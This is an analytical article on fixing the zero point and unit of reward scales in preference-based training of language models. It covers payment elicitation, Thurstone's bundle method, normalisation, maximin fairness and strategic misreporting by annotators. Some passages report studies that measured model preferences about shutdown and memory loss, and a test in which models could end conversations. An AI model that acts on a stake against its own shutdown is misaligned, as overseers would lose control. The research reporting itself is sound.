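In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) first prove that no algorithm can always find the best available language model if its only data is which response in each pair is better. They ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which seems to give a ready-made scale.

The proof uses two models and two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to a different prompt. Suppose two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both and will choose the wrong one for one developer. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each and wins more comparisons. The theorem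 by Zhao and colleagues limits how well any algorithm can do in the worst case, while this one shows only that any algorithm must sometimes fail.

Annotators ranked the responses and, to measure the size of each improvement, stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. In another version, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset combines both versions and has over 25,000 judgements from five people. Nobody paid real money, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. The annotators estimated that giving an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than giving only a preference. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed with each other about 67 per cent of the time.

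The reward model then minimises

(r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response) − payment)².

Payments for an improvement depend only on the difference between two rewards, so a constant added to both cancels, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The payments can therefore set the unit of reward but not its zero point. Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem confirms this by allowing any constant b(x) for each prompt. Someone who would pay 5 dollars to replace a bad answer with a mediocre one gives the same data as someone who would pay 5 dollars to replace a good answer with an excellent one.

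The payments carried information about strength of preference. In one experiment, annotators chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on payments favoured a model they liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for direct training on comparisons. In a simulation, training on exact reward differences gave a 50 per cent higher average reward, although real payments never measure those differences exactly.

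With real payments and full training, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of the time. Weighting each case by its payment widened the gap to 56.7 against 52.8 per cent. Training on payments did worse when the responses differed mainly in style, at 55.6 against 66.7 per cent. The method is meant to give up minor improvements for major ones. On a benchmark of difficult requests, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent.

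The unit is also questionable, because Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they already have. This becomes a serious problem when payments are added across people, because wealthy people get more influence. Suppose members of group 1 would pay 4 dollars to get A instead of B, and members of group 2 would pay 3 dollars to get B instead of A. Adding up the payments favours A. But if group 2 is poorer and a dollar matters twice as much to its members, their 3 dollars represent as much welfare as 6 dollars from group 1, and B should win.

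Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth if wealth multiplies everything a person would pay by the same factor, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. They justify the division by pointing out that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing. That is true for one person's reward, but not when several people's payments train the same model and each person's are multiplied by a different constant. If one annotator had mostly medical prompts and another had mostly matters of style, the division would hide the difference in importance that the payments were meant to reveal. Their theory avoids the question of fairness between people by treating the preferences as those of a single developer.

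A different question about money would also fix an origin. Annotators could say how much they would pay to receive a response instead of none, or how much someone would have to pay them to accept it. Zero would then mean that the response is as good as no response, as it does when people can reject a single response. Questions about combined items can also fix an origin, without involving money.

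### What each kind of data fixes

| Data | What the answers fix | Meaning of zero | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with an outside option | Origin for each prompt, and a unit if the assumed noise is right | As likely to be chosen as rejected | Rebalanced data, similar responses and other reasons for abstaining all move zero |
| Safe and unsafe labels with comparisons | Origin, and a unit if the assumed noise is right | On the boundary of a written safety standard | The model may react to alarming words instead of harm |
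| Desirable and undesirable labels in KTO | Which way to push each response, but neither origin nor unit | The current policy's average reward | The algorithm computes the reference point without asking anyone |
| Ratings with at least three levels | Origin and unit | A chosen point relative to the boundaries between ratings | People may use only the ends of the scale |
| Payments for the better of two responses | Unit only | None | The value of money depends on wealth |

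## Fixing zero by comparing bundles

Ordinary comparisons can reveal a zero if some of the options contain two things. Suppose people choose between a pen, a lamp, and the pen and lamp together. If the pair is worth exactly the sum of its parts, comparing its score with theirs shows where zero lies. Thurstone had called the origin of such a scale arbitrary in 1927. He later proposed this way to find a non-arbitrary one, which he and Lyle Jones published in 1957. Jones published a variant with Shuford and Bock in 1960.

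### How a sum reveals zero

Call two goods X and Y, and let u be their value on a scale where values add, so that u(XY) = u(X) + u(Y). On this scale, something that adds nothing to any bundle has a value of zero. A scale fitted to people's choices may have its zero elsewhere. If every score is k points too high, for bundles as well as for single goods, then s = u + k and

s(XY) = u(X) + u(Y) + k = [s(X) − k] + [s(Y) − k] + k = s(X) + s(Y) − k.

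Rearranging gives k = s(X) + s(Y) − s(XY). If X scores 3, Y scores 2 and the bundle scores 4, then k is 1, and the values are 2 for X, 1 for Y and 3 for the bundle. Adding 10 to all three scores would raise k to 11 and leave these values unchanged. Doubling the scores would double the values, but X would still be worth twice as much as Y. The values are therefore on a ratio scale, unlike the original scores.

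The value of Y is the bundle's value minus the value of X alone, here 1 point, so people would choose the bundle over X 73 per cent of the time. If Y were worth nothing, they would split evenly, and if Y were a nuisance, most would choose X alone. With presents, though, this direct comparison would reveal little, because almost everyone would accept a free lamp, and a choice that everyone makes the same way doesn't show how much more they value the bundle. Comparing the bundle with a third good of similar value is more informative.

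*The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture by Thurstone, describes an experiment of this kind. Several hundred people gave their preferences among possible birthday presents and said whether they would rather receive two of them, A and B, or a third, C. Thurstone assumed that with only four or five objects people would probably not show diminishing returns, so values would add reasonably well. In a later introduction to his collected papers, he reported that an experiment at Chapel Hill had located the zero point of a utility scale and shown that subjective values are additive.

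This works only if the bundles differ in size. If people only compare two presents with two other presents, adding a constant to the value of every present adds twice that constant to both sides, so the choices stay the same.

### What an interaction does to the zero

Goods can affect each other's value. A torch and its batteries are worth more together than apart, while a second dictionary adds little to the first. Let i be the amount by which the bundle's value exceeds the sum of its parts' values. The bundle's score is then s(X) + s(Y) − k + i, so the formula for k gives k − i instead.

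A single bundle can't determine k unless we know how the goods interact. In the example, the formula gave 1, which is the correct k if the goods don't interact. But if overlap between them takes 1 point off the bundle's value, k is 0, and X and Y are worth 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. If having both goods adds 2 points to the bundle's value, k is 3 and Y is worth −1.

Several bundles can test whether values add. Suppose a third good, Z, scores 4. If values add and k is 1, the bundle XZ should score 6 and YZ should score 5. If YZ scores 4.2 instead, the estimate of k from that bundle is 1.8, which conflicts with the others. Five goods make ten pairs, each with its own estimate of k, so an experimenter can check whether the estimates agree within sampling error.

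However, one kind of interaction passes every such test. Suppose each good after the first loses d points of value, whatever it is. A bundle of n goods then scores

(sum of u) − (n − 1)d + k = (sum of (u − d)) + (k + d).

The right-hand side is what an additive scale would produce if every good were worth d points less and k were d points higher. Larger bundles don't help, because the equation holds for any n. Diminishing returns of this regular kind therefore make every good look less valuable than it is, and can give a mildly welcome good a negative value, even when the fit is perfect.

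An experimenter can detect the problem by also offering the option of receiving nothing, which has a value of zero and so should score k. If the bundles imply a k of 1.5 but the empty option scores 1, each extra good in a bundle loses half a point. Comparing the two estimates of k reveals this loss, which can't be detected from bundles alone.

### A zero point for language models

Researchers have also looked for a zero in the preferences of language models themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) reports a zero point that separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. The paper studies "functional wellbeing", the extent to which a model behaves as though it has wellbeing, and doesn't assume that current models are conscious. Fortune (2026) reported that the study covered 56 models and found a clear boundary in most of them.

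According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, Ren and colleagues used three main measures: experienced utility, decision utility and the models' ratings of themselves. In psychology, experienced utility usually means how good something is while it happens, and decision utility means how much weight it has in choices. The models chose between many pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter and helping a user fabricate an insurance claim, and the researchers then fitted a utility to each experience.

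For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores run from 2.30 for a user's positive personal reflections to −1.63 for an attempted jailbreak, in which a user tries to get round the model's safety training. Of the 18 kinds of experience that the Center for AI Safety lists, 8 score above zero and 10 below. Five of those 10, including tedious tasks and writing bad news, score between −0.38 and −0.04, so adding 0.4 to every score would move all five above zero. The highest of the other five is help with deception or fraud, at −1.13. Classifying tedious tasks as negative therefore requires a much more accurate zero than classifying fraud, violent threats and jailbreaks, which would stay below zero even if every score rose by a full point.

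Forced choices between single experiences can't supply that zero, for the same reason that comparisons between responses can't. Agreement between the measures doesn't supply it either. Ren and colleagues found that their measures agree more closely in larger models, which is good evidence that they reflect something in common. But the agreement is a correlation, and adding a constant to one measure doesn't change its correlation with another. If three experiences have utilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, the correlation is perfect, even though one experience is bad according to its utility and all three are rated near the top of the scale.

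The same limit applies to the paper's experiments with "euphorics", inputs that the researchers optimised until models strongly preferred them. The optimisation used only forced choices, but the models' average self-rating also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. This shows that the measures move together, but not whether 5.3 was already good. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains that even for people, it is disputed which point on a wellbeing scale is neutral.

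A test that gave models a tool to end the conversation is more directly relevant to the zero point. Models used the tool significantly more often in very negative conversations, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The test links the scores to the models' behavior and gives the models a kind of outside option.

However, stopping would become more common as scores fall no matter where zero was. Checking the zero requires finding the score at which a model is as likely to stop as to continue. If that score were −1.5 and stopping followed a logistic curve with the same unit as the utilities, the model would end only 23 per cent of conversations that score −0.3, although the fitted zero counts them as bad. Training could also make the stopping point differ from zero. A model that has learned to keep helping might continue through conversations that are bad for it, and one that has learned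 to refuse jailbreaks might stop them early for that reason alone. Ren and colleagues speculate that safety training may have lowered the scores of jailbreaks.

The zero also matters for comparisons between models. The AI Wellbeing Index gives the share of a model's interactions that are not "confidently negative", and larger models score lower on it than smaller ones in the same family. Larger models could be having more bad experiences. They could also be choosing more consistently, in which case more of their slightly negative experiences may count as confidently negative without any experience changing sign.

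### Do values add, and does the question matter?

To apply the bundle method to a language model, we would have to assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the experiences in it. This assumption could fail if a second identical request is more tedious than the first, or if a friendly conversation matters more after an abusive one. The model also usually chooses between descriptions of bundles without experiencing either one, so its choice may depend on the length or order of the text.

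In a small test of additivity, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, which ranged from writing a short poem to designing a deadly virus, and then between sequences of two tasks. One of the twelve was to do nothing, which had a rating of 0 by definition. The ratings of sequences rose with the sum of the ratings of their two tasks, but the fit was far from perfect. For Haiku, doing nothing ranked below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This is impossible on an additive scale with doing nothing at zero, because two tasks that are each better than doing nothing must also be better than doing nothing when combined.

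The test also gave some support to the idea of a zero. Each task's rating had the same sign in both models, whether they answered freely or had to pick an option in a fixed format, but the sizes of the ratings changed substantially. Whether the models preferred a task to doing nothing was therefore more stable than the exact ratings needed for a sum. The models compared sequences only with other sequences, so their choices could locate a zero only because doing nothing was one of the tasks.

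The effect of the format raises a wider problem, which Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, studied by changing only the way of asking. Eight models faced 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five instruments, meaning five prompt formats for eliciting a preference:

- a forced choice between two outcomes;
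- a prediction by the model of its own forthcoming choice;
- two "ramps", in which the model collects points until the cost attached to them becomes too high, with the cost described in numbers or in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another.

Hung then calculated that 87.6 per cent of the variation in scores that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave 28 per cent on average and at most 44. Forced choices and predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung cautions that an error in the direction of the verbal ramp could explain the negative correlation.

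These results don't show that models have no preferences, because the 87.6 per cent concerns only differences between models and leaves out preferences they all share. Three of the eight models, including Claude, also gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. But the shared preferences also depended heavily on the instrument. The part of the ranking common to all models and instruments accounted for 18 per cent of total variation, while changes in the models' shared ranking from one instrument to another accounted for 30 per cent.

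Hung standardised the scores for each model and instrument, which gives each set an average of zero, so the study can't show whether the instruments have different zero points. It still matters for the bundle method, because a separate k for each instrument can correct a difference in zero points but not a difference in how the instruments rank the outcomes.

The growing agreement in *AI Wellbeing* is compatible with this. Ren and colleagues mostly studied everyday conversations, while Hung studied outcomes that affect a model's own future, about which models may have less settled preferences. One of these outcomes was the freedom to leave a distressing interaction, which is close to what the stop button offers. Hung could not separate any stable difference between models on this outcome from noise. However, Hung only asked the models about leaving and did not build the behavioural test that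 had been planned. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combined verbal and behavioural tests. It found that the two agreed better for some models and conditions than for others, and that answers were inconsistent when the set-up changed slightly.

### What a study of annotators would require

People's preferences between responses pose a different problem, because two responses to the same prompt overlap. Someone who has a good soup recipe gains little from a second recipe for the same soup. A bundle should therefore contain responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and an explanation of a tax form.

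One bundle also has to lack a response to a prompt that the other bundle covers, so that zero means the value of no response. If both bundles contain a recipe and a tax explanation, the free constants for those two prompts appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

Take the two-group example, in which group 2's scores for A, B and C might be 1, 2 and 3 or 4, 5 and 6. Suppose ordinary comparisons show that, for a second prompt, group 2 puts response Q 2 points above response P. Its members now choose between

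- A for the first prompt and P for the second;
- no response to the first prompt and Q for the second.

The first bundle's lead is u(A) + u(P) − u(Q), or u(A) − 2. If A is worth 1, the lead is −1 and annotators choose the first bundle 27 per cent of the time. If A is worth 4, the lead is 2 and they choose it 88 per cent of the time. A percentage estimated from fifty independent answers has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so fifty answers would easily distinguish the two sets of scores.

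This is the same zero that annotators would reveal by accepting or rejecting A on its own. Comparing bundles spares them from deciding what counts as acceptable. Instead, their choices show how much quality they would give up on one prompt to get an answer to another. The judgement is harder, though, because each choice involves three responses and two prompts.

Noise can also distort the result. If each response contributes its own independent error, this choice involves three errors instead of the usual two, which makes the spread of the total about 22 per cent larger. A true lead of −1 would then look like −0.82, and a developer who ignored this would value A at 1.18 instead of 1. The points for the two prompts must be the same size too, which they won't be if annotators read recipes carefully and skim tax advice.

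Responses with negative value are a particular problem because annotators can ignore a bad answer. They would then value a bundle with a useless or dangerous response as much as the same bundle without it, so no response would score below zero. To prevent this, the instructions would have to say that the user will read and act on everything in the bundle.

Each prompt has its own constant, and measuring every constant separately would take 100,000 judgements for 1,000 prompts and two groups, with 50 answers for each prompt and group. A developer could use fewer by training each group's reward model on a mixture of ordinary comparisons and bundles, with a missing response counting as zero, and letting the model generalise across prompts. Ordinary comparisons never change the bias term b in the model's last layer, but bundles can, because in the choice above b counts twice in the first bundle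 and once in the second.

The developer would still need to test whether the values add, by pairing the same response with several different prompts, including some bundles of three, and checking that its estimated value stays the same. Some annotators should also see the response alone and accept or reject it, because bundle comparisons alone would miss a regular loss for each extra response. Under maximin, a disagreement of half a point between the two methods need not affect the decision. But if one method put the constant for group 2's scores at 1 and the other put it at 3, the choice between B and A would depend on which method the developer used.

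## Whether one person's zero matches another's

Suppose a developer has asked two groups enough extra questions to fix each group's zero exactly, so that a score of zero means a response is no better or worse than no response. The groups may still not be equally well off at zero, because one might manage well without an answer while the other has nobody else to ask.

If the scores in the two-group example measure gains over no response in a common unit, then adding each group's gain to its starting level shows how well off that group ends up.

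| Level without a response (group 1, group 2) | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | (9, 5) | (7, 6) | (5, 7) | B |
| 10 and 4 | (15, 5) | (13, 6) | (11, 7) | C |
| 4 and 10 | (9, 11) | (7, 12) | (5, 13) | A |

The measured zeros are the same in every row. Maximin applied to the gains alone helps the group that benefits least from the response. Helping the group that is worst off after receiving the response requires level comparability, which the measured zeros provide only if they stand for equal welfare.

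### Zeros made from the scores themselves

Many developers skip the extra questions and normalise the scores they have. The table shows each group's scores for A, B and C under four normalisation conventions.

| Convention | A | B | C | Maximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 1) | B | A |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | (1.22, −1.22) | (0, 0) | (−1.22, 1.22) | B | Tie |
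| Worst 0, best 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | B | Tie |
| Best 0 | (0, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−4, 0) | A or B | A |

None of these results changes if training adds a constant to one group's scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, prove a stronger result for the second convention, which is called standardising. Suppose one reward is a positive multiple of another plus a constant, so that R₂ = aR₁ + b. Its average is then aμ₁ + b and its standard deviation is aσ₁, where μ₁ and σ₁ belong to R₁. Standardising gives

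(R₂ − aμ₁ − b) / (aσ₁) = (R₁ − μ₁) / σ₁,

so the two standardised rewards are identical.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the cycle of preference collection and training four times. They wanted to know how closely each small reward model matched the larger "gold" model that stood in for annotators. Both models scored the same preferences, so differences in zero and unit were irrelevant to this comparison, and standardising the scores was the right way to remove them.

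Those differences may be real between groups. Suppose one group's measured gains from three responses are 1, 2 and 3, and another's are −9, −8 and −7. The first group would rather have any of the responses than none, and the second would rather have none. Standardising gives both groups −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A developer who does this is in effect assuming that the average response leaves everyone equally well off.

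The result under each convention also depends on which responses the developer includes. Response D from the Nash welfare example scores (1, −6), and neither group would choose it. If D is included, centring on the average gives A scores of (2.5, 1) and B scores of (0.5, 2), so maximin switches from B to A. Zero-one scaling also switches to A, because group 2's score for A rises from 0 to 0.78 when D becomes its worst response. Standardising keeps B, but only narrowly, since the lowest group score is 0.30 for B and 0.28 for A. Adding D has no effect when the best response is set to zero, but adding a group's new favourite can. For example, adding a response that scores (0, 6) instead of D changes the result from a tie between A and B to a tie between B and C.

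Wolf and colleagues calculate the average and standard deviation over a sample of prompts and the current policy's responses, so changing the prompts or the responses can also move the zero. Subtracting a single average for each group does not remove each prompt's free constant.

Normalising each prompt separately removes those constants but gives every prompt equal weight. A group's scores might span 4 points on a medical question and 0.2 points on a question about punctuation, and zero-one scaling would rescale both to a range of 1. When a group is nearly indifferent between responses, this mostly magnifies estimation error.

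Kim and colleagues review several of these conventions as ways to fix the free constant in a single reward. One of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation s. This has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β, the weight of the KL penalty, by s. Kim and colleagues divide β by s instead, but multiplying the whole objective by s shows that the weight should be βs. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the responses receive nearly equal rewards.

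Another scheme in their review gives "I don't know" a reward of zero, with correct answers above it and incorrect ones below. The sizes of the other rewards then determine when a model should guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 3, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure. This zero is tied to a particular answer, so adding D wouldn't move it. But "I don't know" may delay one person by a few minutes and leave another without help in an emergency. Kim and colleagues conclude that all these schemes rely on criteria from outside the data, and that how to choose them in a principled way is an open problem even for one reward.

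### The reference policy as a common zero

A developer could also set each group's zero at its average reward under the reference policy, the model that training starts from. Scores then measure how much each group gains from training. This can give the starting model a decisive influence on the result, though it seems fair because every group starts from the same model.

A policy is Pareto-efficient if no alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. If the reference policy is Pareto-efficient and is one of the available options, maximin on gains returns either it or another policy that is exactly as good for every group.

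1. Every group's gain from the reference policy is zero, so its lowest gain is zero.
2. If another policy's lowest gain were above zero, every group would prefer it, and the reference policy would not be Pareto-efficient.
3. If another policy's lowest gain is exactly zero, no group loses. Since the reference policy is Pareto-efficient, no group can gain either, so the two policies are equally good for everyone.

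In the example, A, B and C are all Pareto-efficient. Using A as the reference gives gains of (0, 0) for A, (−2, 1) for B and (−4, 2) for C, so A wins. B and C also win when they are used as the reference.

Allowing lotteries doesn't help. The scores of A, B and C lie on a straight line, where group 1's score plus twice group 2's is always 7, so every mixture of them is Pareto-efficient. If the reference policy picks A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the groups average 4.4 and 1.3. Maximin on gains leaves those averages unchanged, because raising one group's average would lower the other's.

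Real reference policies usually leave room for everyone to gain, so training would not stop at once. The starting point still affects how the groups share the improvement. If the reference response scores (1, 0), the lowest gains from A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and maximin picks B. If it scores (3, 0), the lowest gains are 1, 0 and −2, and maximin picks A, which leaves group 1 better off than B would because group 1 started higher. A developer who resets the zero to the latest policy in each round of training would also lock in any Pareto-efficient compromise reached in an earlier round.

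### The case for the zero-one rule

Setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 is an old idea in social choice theory. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual reasons for this and similar normalisations. One is that normalising gives people an equal say, much like giving each voter one vote to spread over the options. Another is that it stops anyone from dominating a sum by reporting enormous numbers. A third is that we may care more about the share of their greatest possible happiness that people get than about the amount.

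Not every normalisation that Aziz discusses removes an arbitrary zero. The common "unit-sum" rule, which divides each person's scores by their total, does not. Group 2's scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, but adding 3 to each score first gives 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40.

Aziz's own justification for normalising has the same limitation. An outcome that achieves a fraction α of the highest possible total utility is also approximately Pareto-efficient. This means that no alternative would still be better for someone and worse for nobody if everyone's utility from that alternative were multiplied by α. Aziz points out that this guarantee holds however individual utilities are rescaled. But like Zhong and colleagues' efficiency guarantee, it gets easier to meet as the constant added to everyone's utility grows.

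Adding up zero-one scores is called relative utilitarianism, and it requires a common unit of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define such a unit by a change that can be made to any situation, such as giving someone t more units of some good. If the change raises each person's utility by exactly t, everyone's utility is in the same unit. The unit fixes each person's utility only up to an additive constant, so we can compare gains but not levels. Caradonna and Raines show that relative utilitarianism, the sum of ordinary expected utilities and Nash welfare can all be understood as sums of utilities, with a different common unit for each rule.

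In relative utilitarianism, then, only the division by each person's range affects the ranking of outcomes. Labelling everyone's worst outcome −1 and best outcome 0 would produce the same ranking. Maximin on zero-one scores also requires assuming that people at their worst outcomes are equally badly off.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended that assumption in 1995 without appealing to fairness. Suppose a person's welfare is only the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. Someone at the bottom of their preference ranking has no satisfied preferences, so any two people at the bottom of their own rankings are equally badly off. By the same reasoning, two people at the top are equally well off. If each person's preferences fit a scale with a top and a bottom, we can compare people by how far up their scales they are, but we can't do this if the scales have no limits.

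Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't justify setting a group's worst response in a dataset to 0 and its best to 1. His scale covers everything a person has conceived of, and no one would consider the best of three soup recipes the best possible outcome. On the full scale, the three recipes might lie between 0.700 and 0.701 for one group and between 0.400 and 0.404 for another. Rescaling both ranges to 0 to 1 would discard the difference in level that maximin depends on.

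The rule also gives strange results when people differ in what they can imagine. Someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss has a higher top to their scale, so the same life falls lower on it, while someone who can imagine terrible suffering has a lower bottom and comes out better off. Hausman found such comparisons ethically unacceptable and concluded that welfare can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences.

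In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's paper of the same name, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. Weintraub adds that if we must reject any account of welfare that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible accounts would fail too. Neither view gives a developer much support for using the zero-one rule to compare welfare, because Hausman's would imply that preferences are the wrong basis for the comparison and Weintraub's would leave the rule with no special authority.

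### Neutral points in surveys

Life satisfaction researchers have tried to measure the neutral point, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. This point might serve as a zero that means the same for everyone. In September 2026 the Happier Lives Institute collected eight estimates of this point, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What researchers asked about | Sample | Neutral point |
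|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 people, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
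| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted towards larger samples. The weighted average is less well supported than it looks, because two questions in one unpublished survey make up 88 per cent of the weight.

The choice between these numbers can greatly change the estimated benefit of saving a life. Suppose a charity saves someone who will live another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7. If the neutral point is 5, the benefit is 2 points a year, or 60 in total. If it is 2, the benefit is 5 points a year, or 150 in total. The institute sees problems with every obvious choice. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 would be bad for them. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could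 be bad, even one of constant agony. Anything in between avoids both extremes but has no theoretical justification.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 are from the same pilot study, which asked about lives worth living in one question and about satisfaction in the other. Wording might affect annotators' answers in the same way. If a developer asked group 1 whether a response was acceptable and group 2 whether it was good, the groups' zeros could differ because of the wording alone.

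Asking everyone the same question would not show whether their neutral points mark the same level of welfare. The institute suggests that there may be no universal neutral point, and that if welfare consists in people's own judgements of their lives, each person may set their own. Suppose two people both report 6, but one puts the neutral point at 2 and the other at 5. The first may really be further above the same level of welfare. Or the two may live equally good lives and differ only in how they use the numbers or how demanding they are.

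Some survey researchers look for such differences with vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that every respondent rates. A developer could describe a user and the answer that user received, then ask both groups how well off the user is. If group 1 said 6 and group 2 said 3, the developer might add 3 to group 2's ratings of its own welfare. This correction assumes that both groups imagine the same situation and differ only in how they use the scale, which is hard to check.

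### What makes a life's value zero

The surveys also leave open what a neutral life is. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) begins with the ordinary meaning of its title. If a café has run out of ketchup and offers vinegar for your chips, you might call vinegar better than nothing. "Nothing" here means having the chips without vinegar.

Scoring a response against no response measures how much better or worse off it leaves a person. This gives a clear zero for gains, because a score of zero means the response is no better or worse than none. But people start from different situations, so we can't use these scores to tell who started out worse off.

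A whole life has no such starting situation, so Brown finds its zero harder to define. Brown requires any definition to make good lives better than lives that aren't good, and bad lives worse than lives that aren't bad. If a definition met this requirement across people, anyone above zero would be better off than anyone below it. Comparing two people on the same side of zero would also require a common unit.

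Brown considers several definitions:

- A life is good if it is better for the person than not existing. However, Brown doubts that we can compare how things are for someone with a state in which that person has no life at all. It also seems possible to say that a woman has a wretched life and yet was not harmed by being born, since she couldn't otherwise have had a better one.
- A life is good if it contains more good than bad. This can go wrong if pain matters more than pleasure. Suppose a life's value is its pleasure minus twice its pain. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth −4, and one with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth −3. The first has more pleasure than pain, so it would count as good, but it is worse than the second.
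- A life is good if it is better than an empty one, such as a life spent entirely in a coma. This correctly classes both lives in the previous example as bad. But some people think that a life without pleasure is itself bad. Theories that don't add up good and bad features may also have no way to say which life is empty.

Brown also considers definitions based on how a life's value changes over time, which depend on what the life would have been worth had it ended earlier. Brown shows that these definitions can't reliably provide a zero for every theory of well-being, so anyone who uses one must rule some theories out.

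A developer using a neutral life as a common zero would therefore have to take a position on what well-being is and work out where each group stands relative to that zero. Scores for answers to a prompt contain little information about those positions relative to zero.

### Gaining from a misplaced zero

Asking people where their zero is creates another problem when the answer affects what they get. Under maximin, a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is. In the example, group 2 can get C, its favourite, by claiming that every response is 3 points worse for it than it is. Group 1 can get A in the same way, and if both do it, B wins again. Each group therefore has a reason to exaggerate more than the other. Checking the comparisons for consistency would not expose this, because neither group has to lie about which response it prefers.

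*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final policy. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by lying. The paper proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, using an example with two annotators and two responses, a and b.

| Annotator 1's report | Annotator 1's scores for a and b | Annotator 2's scores for a and b | Maximin picks |
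|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.375 | a |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' example | 0, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.375 | b |
| Same exaggerated gap, higher level | 0.5, 1.25 | 0.5, 0.375 | a |
| True gap, lower level | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.375 | b |

In their example, annotator 1 pretends that a is worthless and so gets b, which is truly worth 0.75 to that annotator, instead of a, which is worth 0.5. The lie also exaggerates the gap between the responses from 0.25 to 0.75. The last two rows, which extend the example, show that the lie works because it moves the zero, not because it exaggerates the gap. Annotator 1 gains nothing by reporting the same exaggerated gap at a higher level, but still gets b by moving the zero and reporting the true gap.

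Under the sum, nobody has a reason to lie about their zero, but people can still gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. In another of the paper's examples, a is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, while b is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. The sum favours a by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator again pretends that a is worthless, the totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins.

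Normalising prevents people from inflating all their scores, as Aziz notes, but they can still misreport the outcomes that set the scale. With A, B, C and D available, maximin on zero-one scaled scores chooses A. If group 2 falsely claims that D, its worst response by far, is no worse than A, its scaled score for A falls from 0.78 to 0, and maximin chooses B, which group 2 prefers to A.

Preventing all such lies can greatly lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, falls short of the best average reward by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a deterministic strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one particular voter. For example, ten annotators might each have a different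 favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but all share a second choice worth nearly 1. Following one annotator would give an average reward of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 1.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on various features of a response and takes the median weight for each feature. Someone whose weight is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating. The method then picks the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of these medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. They assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which may be unrealistic, since adding detail to an answer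 usually makes it longer.

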